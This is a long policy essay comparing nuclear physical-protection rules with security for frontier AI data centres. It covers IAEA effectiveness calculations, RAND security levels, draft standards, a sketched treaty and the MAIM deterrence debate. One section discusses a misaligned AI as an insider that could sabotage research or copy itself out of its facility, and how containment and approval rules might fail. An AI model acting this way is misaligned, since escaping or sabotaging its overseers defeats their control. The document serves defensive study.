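American law is more explicit. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator, ruled that an applicant for a reactor licence need not design the plant to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. An opponent of the planned reactors at Turkey Point in Florida had argued that the licensing process should consider an attack from Cuba. A federal court upheld the commission's position in 1968, and the rule is still in force.

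This division of responsibility is practical, because a power company cannot run an air force and no government would want it to. It may also reassure foreign governments, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. If the state puts air defences around the plant, they fall outside the usual work of physical protection, and a rival can judge them as it would any other military deployment.

### Measuring whether the guards would win

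The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* gives a standard way to test a site against its design basis threat:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that enough guards, with suitable training and equipment, reach the right place before the attackers finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then win, by killing or capturing the attackers or making them give up. The probability of neutralisation is conditional on interruption, so an analyst can multiply it by the probability of interruption.

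Guards can interrupt an attack only if the alarm is timely, meaning that they can arrive in less time than the attackers still need to finish. Saboteurs finish when they have damaged their target, while thieves must also get away with what they steal. The critical detection point is the last place on the attackers' route where detection would still be timely.

Suppose saboteurs have to pass a fence, a building door and a vault door, each with a sensor that has a 0.8 chance of detecting them. The sensors are independent, so a miss at one does not make a miss at another more likely. The saboteurs need 12 more minutes to finish after passing the fence, 9 after the building door and 4 after the vault door. The guards arrive 8 minutes after an alarm.

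An alarm at the fence or the building door would give the guards time to interrupt the attack, but an alarm at the vault door would come too late. The guards therefore fail to interrupt the attack only if the fence and building sensors both miss it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the probability of interruption is 0.96. If the guards have a 0.85 chance of winning the fight, the system's effectiveness is 0.96 × 0.85, or about 0.82.

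Now suppose the operator adds a barrier inside the vault that takes 5 minutes to break through. The saboteurs then need 9 minutes after the vault door instead of 4, so an alarm there now comes in time to interrupt them. The attack goes uninterrupted only if all three sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. The probability of interruption rises to 0.992 and effectiveness to about 0.84.

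Two percentage points may seem a poor return on a vault barrier. The fence and building sensors already catch nearly everyone, so there is little left to gain on a day when everything works. The barrier is much more valuable when something goes wrong, as the same arithmetic shows for two less fortunate cases:

| Case | Effectiveness without the barrier | Effectiveness with the barrier |
|---|---|---|
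| Everything works as planned | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Guards take 10 minutes instead of 8 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| An insider disables the fence and building sensors | 0 | 0.68 |

The insider case also shows how much depends on assuming that sensors fail independently. Someone with access to the alarm system could defeat two sensors at once, and a power failure might do the same. The IAEA advises operators to analyse insiders separately because they have access, authority and knowledge that outsiders lack. A guard supervisor, for example, might be able to order a colleague not to search a vehicle.

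In the basic case, the larger weakness is the guards' chance of winning the fight. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 would increase effectiveness to about 0.91 without a new barrier. But this probability is also the harder one to estimate. Analysts can use expert judgement, computer simulations, records of real attacks, or mock attacks known as force-on-force exercises, but the IAEA acknowledges that no method captures everything that affects a fight. Exercises are also expensive to repeat. If the guards won 17 out of 20, the estimate would be 0.85, but the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95.

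A real site also has more than one way in. The IAEA's example is a building with two doors and two vulnerable walls, inside a fence with a gate. An intruder can come through the fence or the gate and then through one of the doors or walls, which makes eight routes. Analysts calculate the probability of interruption for each route and judge the site by the route with the lowest, since a competent attacker may well find it. Strengthening a door does not improve the result if the weakest route goes through a wall.

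### Why the calculation says nothing about a missile

A missile does not cross the fence or open the vault door, so the sensors in the example would register it, at best, when it hit. The guards would still be eight minutes away, so no alarm would come in time and the probability of interruption would be zero.

The formula would give zero at every other site too, however many guards the operator employed. It therefore cannot distinguish a plant that would survive a missile from one that would not. Survival would depend on factors the formula leaves out, such as warning radar, interceptors, the thickness of the concrete and whether the plant had spare equipment elsewhere. These are matters of hardening, which is mostly the state's responsibility.

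A frontier AI site could likewise score highly on this test and remain easy to bomb, which might reassure a rival.

The calculation is also less informative about theft from an AI site than from a plutonium store, because a thief can copy model weights over a network without passing any guards. The IAEA considers a cyberattack alone very unlikely to be enough to steal nuclear material, though it could disable the alarms and help someone else steal it.

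### The first revision since 2011

The IAEA is now revising INFCIRC/225 for the first time since 2011. Experts from more than 60 countries reviewed the text in 2019 and 2020 and concluded that it needed only a limited revision. The IAEA plans to keep the structure and generally change only individual sentences and paragraphs. Drafters are to fix inconsistent definitions and consider adding a little on computer security, insiders, emerging threats, new protective technology, the overlap between safety and security, and maintaining protection during events such as pandemics.

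Work on the new version is slow. A committee of member states approved the plan at the end of 2024. The text had reached the drafting stage by a later committee meeting, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute's summary of that meeting, *Chair's report* (2025). Under the IAEA's timetable, drafting continues until February 2027, and governments comment between July and October of that year. The agency aims to publish in the second quarter of 2029, about 18 years after the previous version.

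Lackner gives good reasons for modest changes. All member states have to agree on them, and an ambitious revision could take so long to enter national law that it overlapped with the next revision. She would mention specific emerging threats only where unavoidable, because the text needs to last at least ten years and nobody can predict which technologies will matter by then.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, draws on her work but wants to go further. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) emphasises insiders, who have had some part in nearly every nuclear theft or act of sabotage whose details are known. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in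 Syria. NTI wants states to maintain formal, regularly reviewed programmes against insider threats at national level, at individual facilities or both.

NTI also wants the IAEA's more detailed guides to set a minimum threat for every nuclear power plant and all Category I material. This threat would include a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders in more than one team, collaboration between the insider and outsiders, drones, cyberattacks, and plausible tactics that nobody has yet used. States would still write their own design basis threats, but a government that followed the guides could no longer leave out a difficult attacker to save money. NTI also wants realistic mock attacks at the sites where theft or sabotage could do the most harm, managed by a unit independent of the site's security operation.

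Newer reactor designs increasingly use uranium enriched to just below 20 percent, which is never classed as Category I, no matter how much of it a plant holds. NTI suggests researching whether such fuel needs different protection. NTI also wants states to keep weapons-usable material at as few sites as possible, which no version of INFCIRC/225 has yet recommended.

NTI argues that nuclear security can no longer consider only non-state terrorists, because governments now deliberately target energy infrastructure, including nuclear plants. It acknowledges that state-backed threats are outside the IAEA's traditional remit. Its proposed wording is more cautious than its argument. The minimum threat does not include foreign armed forces, and the draft text would leave each state to specify which attacks from a distance a plant must withstand.

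The drone proposals could still make it harder to distinguish guarding a plant from hardening it. NTI wants each design basis threat to include tactics that adversaries have used in the country or nearby, which in some regions would include drone attacks on nuclear plants. An operator might respond with jammers, netting or even guns. These would probably do little to stop a foreign air force, but they look more like military defences than fences and vetting do.

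## The case for a shared duty to secure AI sites

Criminals could use weights stolen from an American AI company to attack a hospital in China, or weights stolen from a Chinese company to attack one in the United States. Each government therefore has reason to want the other country's companies to guard their models well. States accepted a duty to guard nuclear material for much the same reason, and in some ways the reasoning fits AI better.

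### Why a rival might want better locks

Stolen plutonium is a fixed quantity of metal that the police may find, and a thief who sells it no longer has it. Someone who steals model weights can sell them many times and still keep a copy, and no police force could be sure of finding every copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was then among the best in the world. The nuclear treaty's duty to help recover stolen material would be of little use for AI, so nearly all the benefit of an AI treaty would have to come from preventing thefts.

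Thieves would also get a more dangerous product than the public does. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training, as Lisa Thiergart notes in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres. She co-leads a group that drafts standards for the highest level of AI security. One of the group's aims is to keep unsafe models from "malicious state and non-state actors", according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a short Foresight Institute profile. Governments disagree about which states are malicious, but nearly all of them fear some non-state group.

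Companies will probably spend too little on this protection if governments leave it to them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that a private firm does not bear all the harm from a breach, which also affects national security and the firm's competitors. The same reasoning can be extended to governments. A government deciding how strictly to regulate its AI companies will mainly consider the harm to its own citizens, although much of the damage from a leak may occur abroad. A treaty would give it a reason to consider the damage abroad too.

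A government could accept a duty to secure AI sites against criminals and still expect its spies to get into its rivals' sites, because security that stops a gang may not stop an intelligence agency. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 ways to steal weights to be probably beyond criminals and terrorists but feasible for state operations. States that want to steal from one another could therefore still agree to let their rivals improve security. A treaty built on this cynical basis may be fairly stable.

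When a state steals a model, it also creates another copy that somebody has to guard. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. If one government steals a model from another, criminals could then get it from the government that stole it.

### Proposals that come close

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes security part of a larger set of institutions. Companies already had to tell some governments how they protected their sites and weights, and Belfield expects these requirements to become stricter as models become more capable. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would harmonise and monitor the national rules. Countries without a certified regime would not be able to import advanced AI chips.

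The chip rule resembles the export terms that nuclear suppliers adopted in 1978, and chip suppliers may have even more leverage. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that the nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. The proposal is mainly meant to assure governments that nobody is conducting unsafe, insecure or secret training runs, and protecting weights is only a small part of it.

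Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, want a much more drastic agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Its members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones to prevent smuggling, and ban any concentration of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

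Under that agreement, each government would have a direct interest in whether its rival's chips stayed where they belonged. But the monitoring would be closer to nuclear safeguards than to physical protection, because inspectors would mainly check what the owners did with the chips.

IAPS wants governments to develop a security standard for AI data centres in phases, starting with current best practice and eventually specifying enough protection to resist sophisticated state attackers. Companies could use the standard to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are, and governments could make compliance a condition of contracts or exports. The standard might suit a treaty, but its purpose is to protect Western nations from rival states. IAPS addresses its recommendations to Western nations, names China and Russia as likely attackers, and wants to move the supply of key components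 out of China.

The top ten priorities in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, also did not include an international agreement. Participants rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. The rest of the top ten were technical work and cooperation within or between companies and governments, such as sharing information about incidents.

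None of these proposals is an AI version of the Amended Convention. Belfield takes the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models. Scher and colleagues want to stop a technology rather than guard it, and IAPS is writing for one group of countries. An advocate of a shared duty would have to combine parts of these proposals with the technical standards engineers have begun to write.

### Standards that a treaty could use

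RAND's five security levels are the usual starting point, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. The SL5 measures in this table come from a later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
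| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Software that hinders copying, approval by several people, sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, shielded equipment, two-person rule |

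RAND intended the levels as a guide for security teams, and explicitly not as a complete standard or compliance regime. A treaty could still use the scale, because it lets governments specify concisely how strong an attacker a site must defeat.

The SL5 draft, from the SL5 Task Force, is more detailed. Thiergart co-leads the task force, a non-profit group with participants from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It is planning for an attack equivalent to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

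Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of an already isolated network. Only approved, cryptographically signed code could run there. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, in case every other defence failed.

If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under five hours over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, even if the thief uses all of that bandwidth. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which companies increasingly want to do.

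The American government has started work on its own standard. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, as SP 800-239. They compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that guidance may miss. These include attackers who corrupt training data or intercept traffic between data centres that are training a model together.

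The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative, so it omits most of what a nuclear security specialist would call physical protection. It is also voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, warns that the final version may end up in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

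Ordinary security standards leave gaps at AI sites because they were written for other kinds of buildings. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, examines the most widely used standards. These tend to rely on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre, but much of the traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside, in volumes that may be too large to inspect. Developers also save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a failure. The standards do too little to protect these copies, even though a late checkpoint would give a thief most of the value of the finished model.

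IAPS complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. That complaint is becoming outdated, although the SL5 and NIST texts are only drafts. The European standards body ETSI has also published requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

### An AI convention, clause by clause

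The following sketch fits published ideas into the framework of the Amended Convention, but none of the authors it draws on has proposed the whole scheme.

Its central clause would oblige each member to set up and maintain an appropriate regime to protect the frontier AI sites on its territory against theft and sabotage. Sabotage would need a new definition, because the nuclear one depends on a release of radiation. It could be defined as tampering that makes a model dangerous to its users, for example by corrupting its training data. This definition would exclude an attack that only switched off the chips.

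Each state would also need a regulator. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and designed an AI version. Developers of high-risk models would register them, assess their own security and submit a plan. A new institute in the Department of Commerce would assign each model a risk tier, inspect the site and impose penalties, up to suspending operations. Mitch and colleagues think this would achieve more security than voluntary schemes but cost industry the most. Under the Amended Convention, a regulator should be independent of bodies that promote the industry, so the Department of Commerce, whose job is to promote American business, may be a poor place for the institute.

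Regulators would then have to define the threat that AI sites must protect against, as the design basis threat does for nuclear sites. SL3 looks like a sensible minimum for the most dangerous models. It covers criminals, terrorists and insiders, roughly the same attackers that nuclear operators prepare for. Each state could decide whether to also require protection against foreign intelligence agencies. Some companies would still need to make real improvements to reach SL3. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met it, and in May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Both assessments are now old, and Thiergart's was informal.

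RAND's levels would also suit a long-lasting treaty because each level is defined by the kind of attacker a company can stop. To stay at SL3, a company would have to improve its defences as criminals acquired better tools, including AI. A treaty that instead listed approved locks and software would soon be out of date.

Rules on insiders could follow the SL5 draft, which has five tiers of vetting and monitoring. Staff with the most sensitive access would be interviewed, along with people who know them. These staff would also accept restrictions after leaving the company. Nobody could be alone in areas that hold protected information. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

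Governments could help with vetting, but their methods do not suit the industry very well. In her talk, Thiergart says that American clearance procedures are too slow for AI companies, and that many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens and may be impossible to replace. A treaty would do better to require vetting based on a person's access rather than nationality. A rule against foreign staff might also drive researchers to the country with the loosest rules.

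The first offence would be stealing model weights. A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the text should cover unauthorised copying as well as taking. It should also cover knowingly buying or passing on stolen weights, threatening to release them, and sabotage. Members would prosecute suspects or extradite them, as under the nuclear treaty, though a government is unlikely to hand over its own spies.

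Distillation is harder to classify. It means asking a model many questions and using the answers to train a cheaper imitation. Guo and Tomlinson treat it as a form of theft, but it can look a lot like heavy use by a paying customer. A first treaty should probably leave it to contracts and national law.

After a theft, a member would have to warn the states most at risk and tell them what the model could do, so that they could prepare. Some companies do not even tell their own government. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign state. Members would also have to agree on what to report, but FAI found no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint.

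States may resist the duty to tell other states about a theft more than any other clause. A state that tells a rival that criminals have its best model also reveals that there is a copy to look for. The nuclear treaty requires only "appropriate steps" to inform other states after a theft, and negotiators could probably get no more than that in an AI treaty.

### What replaces the kilogram

A graded approach needs a way to rank what a site holds. The IAEA recommendations rank nuclear material by type and weight. Two kilograms of plutonium belong in Category I in any country, and will still belong there in thirty years. Two hostile governments with decent scales and laboratories will reach the same classification.

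Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is the closest equivalent. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and large runs need thousands of specialised chips that are hard to hide. Belfield notes that governments adopted compute thresholds as a stand-in for capability, partly because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. In 2024, 10²⁶ operations was becoming the usual threshold for extra scrutiny.

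Capable models can fall well below that line. Scher and colleagues cite two near-frontier models of 2025, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, that took only about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Their developers published the weights, so these models did not need protection from theft. But a treaty that reserved its strictest protection for models above 10²⁶ operations would not have given it to a secret model trained in the same way. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a model is above the line, since public data allow confident estimates of training compute for only some models.

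Better algorithms explain much of the problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years and only 10²⁴ after about four and a half. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if it took less compute to train.

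A threshold based on harm should therefore fall over time, by nearly two thirds a year at that rate. Regulators have usually planned to raise it. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it still covers only a few frontier systems. This makes sense for monitoring the newest models, but it would steadily remove protection from dangerous older ones. Scher and colleagues propose much lower thresholds, banning training above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring it above 10²². They admit that models trained at their limit will become more capable as algorithms improve.

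Testing what a model can do avoids this problem. The SL5 draft applies to "covered models", meaning those that pass capability thresholds. A treaty could give the highest grade to a model that can substantially help ordinary criminals carry out a mass-casualty attack, however little compute was used to train it.

Testing a model's abilities has weaknesses that weighing nuclear material does not. The SL5 draft lets each company set its own thresholds, which would be too lenient for a treaty between rivals. Testers may miss an ability because they did not prompt the model in the right way. Governments may also be reluctant to share their most revealing tests, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain information about how to build one. Test results also come late, after a thief has had months to steal a checkpoint.

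The two measures work better together. Before training, the regulator could assign a provisional grade based on the planned compute, the developer's methods and the abilities of its earlier models. The site would have to meet that grade's requirements from the first day of training. Testers would examine checkpoints during training and the finished model afterwards, and the regulator would raise or lower the grade to match their findings.

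A developer might plan a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations with a much-improved algorithm. A fixed line at 10²⁶ would leave the model in a low grade. Under the combined system, the regulator requires SL3 from the start because the developer's previous model came close to the danger threshold for hacking. If tests of the finished model find no dangerous ability, the developer can relax to SL2 after a few months of unnecessary security. Starting at SL2 could have let someone steal a dangerous model.

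Research secrets would need separate grades. An idea that makes training ten times cheaper has no compute total, and nobody can test its abilities directly as they could a model's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a parallel scale for such ideas and note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research. Even so, a treaty that graded only models could leave research secrets unprotected from theft.

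Like the Amended Convention, the treaty could require a graded approach and leave the categories to separate guidance, so members would not have to agree on the details in the treaty itself. This would work only if someone kept the guidance current. The nuclear recommendations date from 2011, but AI guidance might need an update every year.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the best of these open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months. One objection to guarding closed models is that a criminal can simply wait for a free one that is nearly as good. RAND accepts part of this objection, agreeing that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it.

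A model's security grade should depend on how much a thief could do with it that he could not do with a model he can download. The grade should therefore fall when an equally dangerous model becomes freely available. Plutonium has no such rule, because leaving it unsecured is no safer when other people have some.

Securing a closed model that is still ahead of open models delays attackers' access to its abilities. If open models trail by six months, a gang that steals a new closed model gets its abilities up to six months early. Without the theft, defenders with lawful access can spend those months using the same model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The delay helps substantially with software that its owners can update in weeks, but much less with old hospital equipment or a biological threat that might take years to prepare for.

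A thief's head start could be longer with models that companies keep to themselves. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable systems to create more value by doing research inside the company than by serving customers. A stolen copy of one of these could be well ahead of any model on sale to the public, and further ahead of any free one.

Thiergart gives a different reason to maintain security if China catches up and publishes its models. Once AI systems do most AI research, even a short interruption could make a country lose the race, so rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other. This may be a good reason for an American company to protect itself, but it is a poor argument for a shared duty because it gives China no reason to want the American site to be secure.

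The harder problem is that a country could guard every site perfectly against theft and still let a company publish the weights of a model that belonged in the highest grade. A treaty could forbid members to allow such releases, but then it would regulate what owners do with their own property. Countries whose companies compete by giving models away would have much more to lose from that rule than from a duty to hire guards. Without the rule, the treaty would delay criminals only as long as every capable developer chose not to publish.

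### A prisoner as well as a treasure

Unlike nuclear material, an advanced AI system might try to escape its facility if its training gave it aims its developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a system as a new kind of insider, which might sabotage research or copy itself to an outside computer.

Many of the same defences would help against misaligned AI. A limit on outgoing data slows a model trying to copy itself as much as it slows a thief, and isolation from outside networks hinders both. Thiergart and colleagues say that their measures against states overlap substantially with those needed against misaligned AI, but their current draft has none designed specifically for that danger. They leave those to later versions.

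The two-person rule shows why security may be difficult to add later. The rule works because two employees are unlikely to turn traitor together. If a company lets AI agents approve sensitive actions, two copies of one model may share a fault, so the second approval adds little protection. Calculations of a nuclear site's security effectiveness have a similar weakness when one insider can disable two alarms. A treaty could require one of the approvals to come from a human, or at least from a differently trained system.

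Stronger containment may not be enough for the most capable systems. Thiergart believes that nobody could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and that containment can only provide time to find a better solution. If she is right, a site could comply with every clause of the treaty and still become unsafe as the model inside it improved.

The danger that an AI system could escape its owners' control would give rivals another reason to care about each other's security. China and the United States would each have little to gain from the escape of the other's system. But a treaty that promised containment would have to specify when a model was too capable for any site to hold, and what its owner should do then. The nuclear rules needed no such provision, because a thicker vault can always hold more plutonium.

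## The case for leaving AI projects open to disabling

A treaty modelled on the Amended Convention would set a minimum level of protection and let each member exceed it by any amount. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason for a maximum as well. It argues that peace between the great powers may come to depend on each being able to disable the other's most dangerous AI projects.

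### Why a rival would sabotage the leader

If only one state had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons far faster than its rivals. Some of these might neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent, for example by locating its submarines or shooting down its missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outcome a strategic monopoly, because the fate of every other state would depend on the will of the leading state.

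Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to a decisive lead in AI is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over all AI research and build their own successors. A lead of a few months could then become too large for anyone to close. A rival would have reason to fear the project whether or not it went well, because the rival would be at the leader's mercy if the leader kept control of its AI, and the AI might kill people everywhere if the leader lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds, and a government that foresees this has much less reason to start one.

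Under MAIM, rivals sabotage an AI project before the danger has fully arrived, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because a project that some rival is likely to wreck is a poor investment whichever rival does it.

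The paper arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres or power plants to wider hostilities that may have nothing to do with AI. States would explain the ladder to one another in advance so that nobody mistakes a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary and deny advocating attacks, but they still want large data centres built far from cities so that a strike would endanger fewer people.

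The standoff is supposed to be temporary. It would give states a reason to accept inspections and, eventually, to develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a prediction and as something to preserve. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates the two and estimates how likely the prediction is. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then another 60 percent that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. They are one analyst's guesses, but on his figures MAIM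 is a serious possibility rather than the default that Hendrycks and colleagues call it.

### A treaty that limited defences

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two sites for shooting down the other's long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they cut this to one site each. A strong defence could have made it safer for either country to attack, so both had reason to promise not to defend their own cities.

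Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The 100 that survive can still ruin the attacker's cities, so the attack makes no sense. If the attacker can also shoot down 100 missiles, it might expect to escape retaliation. The other side can work this out too, so it has a reason to build more missiles or to fire first in a crisis.

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data centres. While both countries' projects are open to sabotage, neither can expect to complete a bid for dominance. A fortified data centre could let its owner try. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call for formal understandings not to fortify data centres, but they do not specify what level of protection would count as fortification or who would check.

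Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mazarr argues that the superpowers avoided open war during the Cold War because each side's weapons could survive a first strike, so neither side could gain by striking first. The superpowers left their cities exposed but protected their missiles in concrete silos and submarines.

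The parallel therefore depends on whether a frontier AI site is more like a city or a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it like a city, which both sides are safer leaving exposed. Mazarr treats it more like a missile, which has to be able to survive an attack so that nobody is tempted to launch one. Neither comparison fits very well, because an AI site can turn into a weapon, unlike a city, and can become more capable every month, unlike a missile in its silo. Hendrycks and Khoja say the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid and that their case depends on the features of AI itself. That is a fair defence of MAIM, but it also means the 1972 treaty lends less support to a ban on fortifying data centres.

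### Why they think burial is impractical

No above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, so a state bent on monopoly might try to build underground. They think it would regret this because construction could take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, whereas an enrichment plant like Iran's at Fordow is small and uses little power. If the next model needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be extremely difficult.

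Burial also would not protect a project from hackers or disloyal employees. Construction would take years, during which rivals could sabotage the site or threaten something else the owner valued.

These are good reasons not to bury a data centre during a race, but they apply less to a patient government that wants one particular capability. If digging adds three years and algorithms keep improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a capability that needed 100,000 chips at the start of the delay would need only about 4,400 of the same chips by the end. The government would probably still be behind the leaders, but it could have a dangerous system in a place that is hard to reach. Delaney mentions another way to avoid sabotage, which is to spread training over many sites.

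Even if fortification always failed, states might still have reason to agree not to try it, because Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even a rumour of it could frighten a rival into acting. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's critical article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of the Hendrycks paper goes further and suggests that a state could threaten to disable any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. In that case, trying to protect a project from attack could prompt one.

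### Locks against terrorists but not against superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues also want model weights and research secrets kept from rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They recommend layered defences, tighter limits on access to the weights, insider-threat programmes and better vetting with government help. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

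A company that followed all this advice would be harder for anyone to steal from, including a superpower. The paper classes the theft of model weights as covert sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals. Better security therefore removes one of the milder ways a rival can restrain the leader, and may leave the rival with the harsher ones.

For theft, the paper resolves this mainly by distinguishing between attackers. It proposes enough security to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but explicitly not enough to stop the most capable states. In RAND's terms, this is roughly SL3 rather than SL5. The paper gives no recommendation for SL4. A small pariah state may have very good hackers, and a company might need much of SL4 to keep them out, but SL4 should also stop the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies.

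Most of the reasons for stopping short of SL5 are practical. Hendrycks and colleagues think that blocking every route a superpower's spies might use could take years and hobble a country's AI industry. They write that at most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Companies would have to remove these people and move the rest somewhere isolated. They add only at the end of the passage that such measures would also make escalation more likely.

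The practical case has weakened since then, at least for sites that run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities that would protect models from advanced state attackers, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. If that is right, countries will increasingly be able to choose whether to leave their weights within a superpower's reach, and they would have to be persuaded to do so on strategic grounds.

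The paper also distinguishes destabilising projects from data centres that merely run consumer services, and suggests that inspections could let states spare the latter. This distinction does not clearly allow very strong protection for the kind of facility RAND describes. In an intelligence recursion, thousands of copies of a finished model would be doing research, and they could do much of it in a building designed to run models. Whether to spare a facility would therefore depend on what its chips were doing, which can change overnight.

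In their 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". This leaves room for modest measures, but the limit depends on how a rival sees them. They also argue that if a state fortifies its project while refusing inspections and talks, others will have ample confirmation that it means harm.

Hardening alone is now weaker evidence that a state is trying to dominate others. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres owned by Amazon, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a target list naming dozens of sites belonging to American companies, as Balents (2026) describes in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*. The attacks support the claim that data centres are easy to damage, but they also give every owner an ordinary reason to want thicker walls.

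### What the critics say, and the replies

Many of the objections concern when a rival would act. Wildeford and Delaney, both of IAPS, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, so a leader could keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that full automation of AI research is a usable red line, and that most projections say it would take months or years to lead to superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is about as late as anyone could draw the line, and would leave little margin for error if AI progressed faster than expected. MIRI prefers to restrict chip factories or large concentrations of computing, which rivals could see much sooner.

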